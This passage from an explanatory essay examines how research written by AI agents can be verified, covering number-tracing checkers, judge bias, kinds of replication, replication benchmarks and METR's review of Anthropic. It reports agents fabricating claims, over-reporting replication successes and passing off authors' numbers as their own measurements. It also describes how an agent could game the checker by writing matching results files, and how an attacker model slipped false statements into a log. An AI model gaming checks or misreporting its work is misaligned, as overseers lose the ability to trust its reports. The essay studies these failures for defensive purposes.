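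Accuracy alone can't explain Astra's 76%. A checker that finds only a third of traceable numbers would certify little more than a third of the numbers in a flawless paper, so it must work much better on Astra's files than on most. Astra may label its results more clearly, which would make them easier to check but not more accurate.

The official judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have checked little beyond the headline results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers, they found that some were traceable but were in crowded sentences, and others appeared in no file because the agent had calculated them while writing.

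Changing the judge also changed the pass rate. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and criteria but a different harness. Claude passed 12 papers on integrity, while the official judge passed six. They disagreed on eight papers, and Claude passed seven of those. If the judges were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Claude was also more lenient on individual criteria, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

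The new judge's grades support the ranking more strongly than the pass rate. Claude failed papers by OpenAI's agents on 1.3% of the criteria, papers by Anthropic's agents on 8.1% and papers by the open-weight models on 23.9%. The official judge put the three groups in the same order, so its higher marks for OpenAI's agents don't seem to come only from bias towards its own developer. Compared with the official judge, Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to tell whether this was bias. Nobody checked which judge was right where the two disagreed. The 114 failures in *Into the Unknown* therefore depend partly on the judge, and a different one might have failed noticeably fewer.

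### Files written to pass the check

All these results come from one benchmark with little machine learning in it, and the share of misplaced numbers may differ elsewhere. Two members of the research team labelled the numbers. They agreed on 45 of the 48 that both labelled, but only after one had revised four labels to follow the written rules. That annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five, each time towards "wrong source". The true number of misplaced results may therefore be higher than 47.

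A more serious problem could develop if people start to rely on the checker, because its code is public and it takes its evidence from files that the agent controls. An agent could pass by writing a results file whose labels repeat the wording of its paper, whether or not an experiment produced the values. This could happen without the agent planning any deception, since training would favour whatever files scored best if developers rewarded agents for certified numbers.

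Dai and colleagues tested their own method against an attacker of this kind. They gave a language model all the checking rules and asked it to add false statements to a log without detection. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed because the second record contained nothing to match. The model did succeed in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the log, since the rules required only that the sentence had occurred. The researchers then changed one line of code so that each genuine sentence could count only once, and the attacker's next 50 attempts all failed. The method worked because the attacker couldn't write to the second record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker would need similar protection, with evaluation software writing the results somewhere the agent can't edit.

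Developers can also prevent many misplaced numbers by having software insert values from the result files, so the agent never retypes them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend this, and Miyai and colleagues found that it greatly reduced copying errors in Jr. AI Scientist. The context score would remain useful because an agent can still tell the software to fetch the wrong value.

None of these measures stops an experiment script from printing any number the agent chooses. K-Veritas records processor and memory use. These records would expose a script that reports hours of training but finishes in a second, though not one that trains a real network for two hours and then prints a better score than the network achieved.

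## Running the work again independently

A second team could expose that last kind of script by training the network again and scoring it with different software. Unlike a record of the original run, a repetition gives new evidence about whether the result holds. How much it adds depends on what the second team changes.

### Four ways to repeat an experiment

Suppose the bird paper reports 86.0% for its new classifier and 84.0% for the baseline. The easiest check is to rerun the same code with the same data and seed. If the classifier scores 86.0% again, the agent didn't invent the number or take it from another experiment. But if near-identical shots of one heron are in both the training and the test data, the rerun repeats that leak. A rerun can also reproduce a meaningless result. For example, the script behind the success rate that FabScore traced to random noise would print much the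 same figure every time.

Training again with new seeds shows whether a result came from a lucky run. If the 86.0% was the best of five seeds that average 84.3%, most of the gain over the baseline disappears. New seeds don't move the heron photographs or correct an unfair comparison, such as one in which the baseline trained for one hour and the new method for three.

In a reimplementation, someone writes new code from the paper's description, so the result no longer depends on a bug in the original program or a step that the paper leaves out. The AI Scientist's two-branch network, whose code discarded the enlarged input, might have scored differently if someone had built it as described. But if the second team downloads the original data split, any flaws in that split will carry over. A lower score is also hard to interpret, because it may come from an error in the new code.

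Testing on new data removes most leaks. A thousand photographs by other people wouldn't include the familiar heron, and they would also remove the advantage a method gains when an agent picks it from thirty versions by test score. The team must score the baseline on the new photographs too, because they may be harder. Testing on a larger model shows whether a gain found on a small one matters for the models people use. New data can still share a flaw with the old. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments, the agents' shortcuts also worked on the second test sets. Finding suitable data can also take substantial work. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) asks agents to replicate claims from social and behavioural science without giving them the new data.

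| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, same seed | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files | Lucky seeds, leakage, code that departs from the paper |
| Same code, new seeds | Results that depend on a lucky seed | Leakage, unfair baselines, overfitting to the test set |
| New code from the description | Bugs, undisclosed steps, leaks in the original code | Leaks in shared data, overfitting to the test set |
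| New data or a larger model | Most leakage, overfitting, gains that vanish at scale | Flaws that the new data share, unfair baselines |

A gain can pass all four checks and still have the wrong explanation. If the bird classifier improved only because it trained for longer, every repetition would show the same gain, and researchers would still need an ablation to find the cause.

### What one replication is worth

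In the screening example, ten undisclosed tries on each of 1,000 ideas produced 461 positive results, of which only 100 (22%) were right. Suppose someone now tests each of the 461 once more on fresh data, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. About 80 of the good ideas pass again, but only 18 of the 361 bad ones do, so 82% of the remaining positive results are right. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × power / false-positive rate

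which here is (100/361) × (0.80/0.05), or about 4.4 to 1. The 461 extra tests add less than 5% to the 10,000 that the agent had already run.

The 5% rate applies only if a bad idea can pass again only by chance. An idea that passed because of a leak will pass almost every time if the replication has the same leak. If a tenth of the 361 bad ideas passed because of such a leak, 36 of them pass again for that reason and another 16 by chance, and only 60% of the surviving results are right. If half did, the figure is 30%. If all of them did, all 361 pass again.

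Replications can also have less power than planned, because a reported gain that was selected by a search usually overstates the true gain. If the true gain is half the reported one, a study designed to have 80% power to detect the reported gain has only about 29% power to detect the true one. It would miss 71 of the 100 good ideas, and just over 60% of all the ideas that passed would be good.

### Agents as replicators

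Repeating published work is difficult even for people. In one long effort, Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162. Agents could make such work much cheaper, and several benchmarks measure how well agents do it.

CORE-Bench, from 2024, tests whether agents can do the simplest check, which is rerunning a paper's own code. In its hardest version, an agent gets the code and data with a short instruction file, and must get the software running and answer questions about the output. The top score was 21% in 2024, but a late-2025 model reached 78%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), and the benchmark's maintainers then declared it solved. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected errors in the benchmark and tested agents on 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and several others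 missed only one.

These scores come from favourable conditions. The tasks are from Code Ocean, a site for runnable research code, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this favours projects that already reproduce. Nadgir and colleagues also found that 20 of the original 45 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the folder, which doesn't test whether the result reproduces. They corrected these tasks in their version. In repeated tests, five agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agents still helped people, more than halving the time a reproduction took in a small randomised experiment on 20 papers.

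*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can rebuild the experiments in 20 ICML 2024 papers without the authors' code, using a detailed marking scheme that gives credit for partial success. In early 2025 the best agent scored 27% on a subset where human researchers scored 41%. A similar but newer benchmark, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), covers 93 tasks from several disciplines, so its scores aren't directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks.

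*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a smaller part of the same job. Functions were removed from the code of 23 language-processing papers, and models had to rewrite them from the text. The best agent passed the tests on 35.7% of the tasks, and models that received the relevant code in a prompt reached 42.9%. These models date from early 2025, but newer ones would still have to guess at details that papers often only imply, such as the order of steps or when to stop. A failed replication may therefore result from an incomplete description in the paper.

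*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary machine learning papers. Four agents each made one attempt to reproduce a result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The researchers chose the results in advance, along with how closely the agents had to match them and a computing budget. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the authors had released code, data and a trained model. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it had to write the code. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents would probably do better.

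Rates this low limit how much anyone can learn from a replication. The table applies them to the screening example, where each result has a 22% chance of being right before replication, and keeps the 5% false-positive rate.

| Share of good ideas the replicator reproduces | Chance that an idea is right if it replicates | Chance that it is right if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 6% |
| 27% | 60% | 18% |
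| 15% | 45% | 20% |

With the weakest replicator, a success still doubles the chance that an idea is right, but a failure lowers it only from 22% to 20%, so a failed attempt is almost no evidence against a paper. In *RECLAIM*, 76 of the 400 attempts ran a faithful version of the experiment and still missed the target. Different seeds or hardware could explain some of these misses, but Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell which ones without a human reproduction on the same machines.

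The replicator's report needs checking too. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but an LLM judge that read the logs and recalculated the scores found only ten of its runs successful, so at least 33 of the claims were wrong by the judge's standard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 successes when the judge found 27. In nine runs, an agent reported a number supplied in the authors' files as its own measurement. In their ICML challenge, Hugging Face's organisers re-verified every claim that a paper was false.

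### Whether a second agent is independent

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one AI system's approval of another's work can mean little. Despite its name, the study didn't rerun any experiments. It gave six older research systems specifications based on eight award-winning ICML papers, and they produced 45 manuscripts. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the 37 they read. Human experts then reviewed those ten, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

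The human reviewers had the same difficulty as any reader without the logs. They reported such claims least often, in 33% of reviews, for CycleResearcher, which only writes text and runs no experiments. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to think that experts can tell when a reported experiment was never run. Gaddipati and colleagues warn of an echo chamber if AI systems screen AI-written research, because the models' shared biases could reinforce the same patterns.

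Rerunning the work is a stronger check than reading it, but two agents from one model family may still make the same mistake. Jr. AI Scientist's coding agent repeatedly used statistics from whole batches of test images because it lacked knowledge of a convention in the field. A replicator based on the same model might well write the same code from the paper's description, get the same inflated score and report a successful replication. Both runs would then share a leak, as in the screening example, though here no file was copied.

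Systems that check their own work offer even less. Ding and colleagues class seven of the nine closed-cycle research systems in their survey as mechanical reruns. In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Running code provides outside feedback, so even a rerun by the same model is worth more than its second opinion, though the value of that feedback depends on the quality of the test.

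Knowing the original result also makes a replication less independent. Maier reports that agents in the 936-agent project that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. A replicator that knows the target is 86.0% may keep adjusting an unclear setting until it reaches that score, then stop. The agents in *RECLAIM* knew their targets. A stricter design would withhold the target, and would also withhold the original code if the aim is to test the paper's description. Using a model from a different developer should also help, although models from different developers learn from much of the same public text.

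The replication benchmarks measure how often agents reproduce published results, so they are little help in estimating how often two agents make the same error. Researchers could measure that by planting known faults in a set of papers, having pairs of agents from the same model family and from different families replicate them, and counting the faults that both agents in a pair miss. Until someone does this, it is safer to count agreement between two agents from the same family as somewhat less than two pieces of evidence.

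### Who should check, and who should pay

A developer can do part of this itself by having a separate team hold secret test data and score each finished method once. Labelling new data takes the most work. The test remains fair only while few decisions depend on it. A developer that sees a disappointing score can also decide not to publish it, so outsiders need to know in advance that the test will take place.

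Auditing a random sample costs less than repeating all the work. If a laboratory's agents write 1,000 reports and an auditor repeats the work behind 50, chosen at random after the reports are final, the auditor has about a 64% chance of picking at least one of the 20 false reports written by a single agent. If five of the 50 are false, the share of false reports among all 1,000 is probably between 3% and 22%. Costs were low in *RECLAIM*, at about $12 per attempt and $66 per confirmed reproduction, because the experiments were small and the models cheap. At SAI's estimate of $8,900 for a typical ICML oral, a sample of 50 would cost $445,000.

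Whoever pays for a replication can influence its result. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Volunteers can afford only small experiments. Conferences and funders could instead reserve part of each project's computing budget for a replication by someone else. The people who benefit from the claim would then pay for the check without choosing who does it.

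METR tests models for several AI companies under a different arrangement. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though it accepts free access to their models. In its largest review of a developer's research so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase came from AI.

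According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

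METR reviewed records and did not repeat experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including training metrics, computing use, and benchmark scores for internal models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on scores measured by Anthropic, which could decline requests for data.

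Even so, the access changed what the public knew, because it let METR make a comparison that no outsider could have made from the published report. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

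Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, and publishing such details might itself increase the risks that METR studies. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that it had relied on redacted material. But readers cannot judge how well that material supports the conclusion, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it.

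A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis without making the evidence public. This would be worth doing because the estimate depends so much on the method. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the writer Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena wouldn't require the company's consent, but Congress would need technical staff to interpret what it received.

### Experiments too large to repeat

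Only a few companies can afford to repeat a frontier training run, and they rarely have reason to. A smaller experiment can often test the same claim. For each paper, *RECLAIM* uses the reported experiment that supports the main result with the least compute, up to a limit of 96 hours on one H100. Even at that size, agents reproduced only one result in 48 attempts on the group of papers that needed the most compute. They used 6% of the compute available to them, so the difficulty of the work limited them more than their budget did.

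A small experiment can mislead because a method may work only on small models, as the failed trial of a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests, or only on large ones. Repeating the experiment at three or four sizes shows whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size, but any prediction for the full-size model is still an extrapolation.

An auditor can still check parts of a large run. Testing the finished model on new data takes little compute compared with training it, and exposes most inflated scores. The auditor can also resume training briefly from a saved copy of the model and compare the result with the original log. This would catch a false log, but it would reproduce any leak in the training data, and it can't show how the model would have turned out with another seed.

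Whether a full repetition is worthwhile depends on how people will use the result. If a company plans to use a method in a training run that costs 100 times as much as the original experiment, repeating the experiment adds 1% to the cost. With a 22% chance that the method works, the repetition is worth the money. The final run can't be rehearsed cheaply, so the developer has to settle most doubts beforehand with experiments small enough to run twice.
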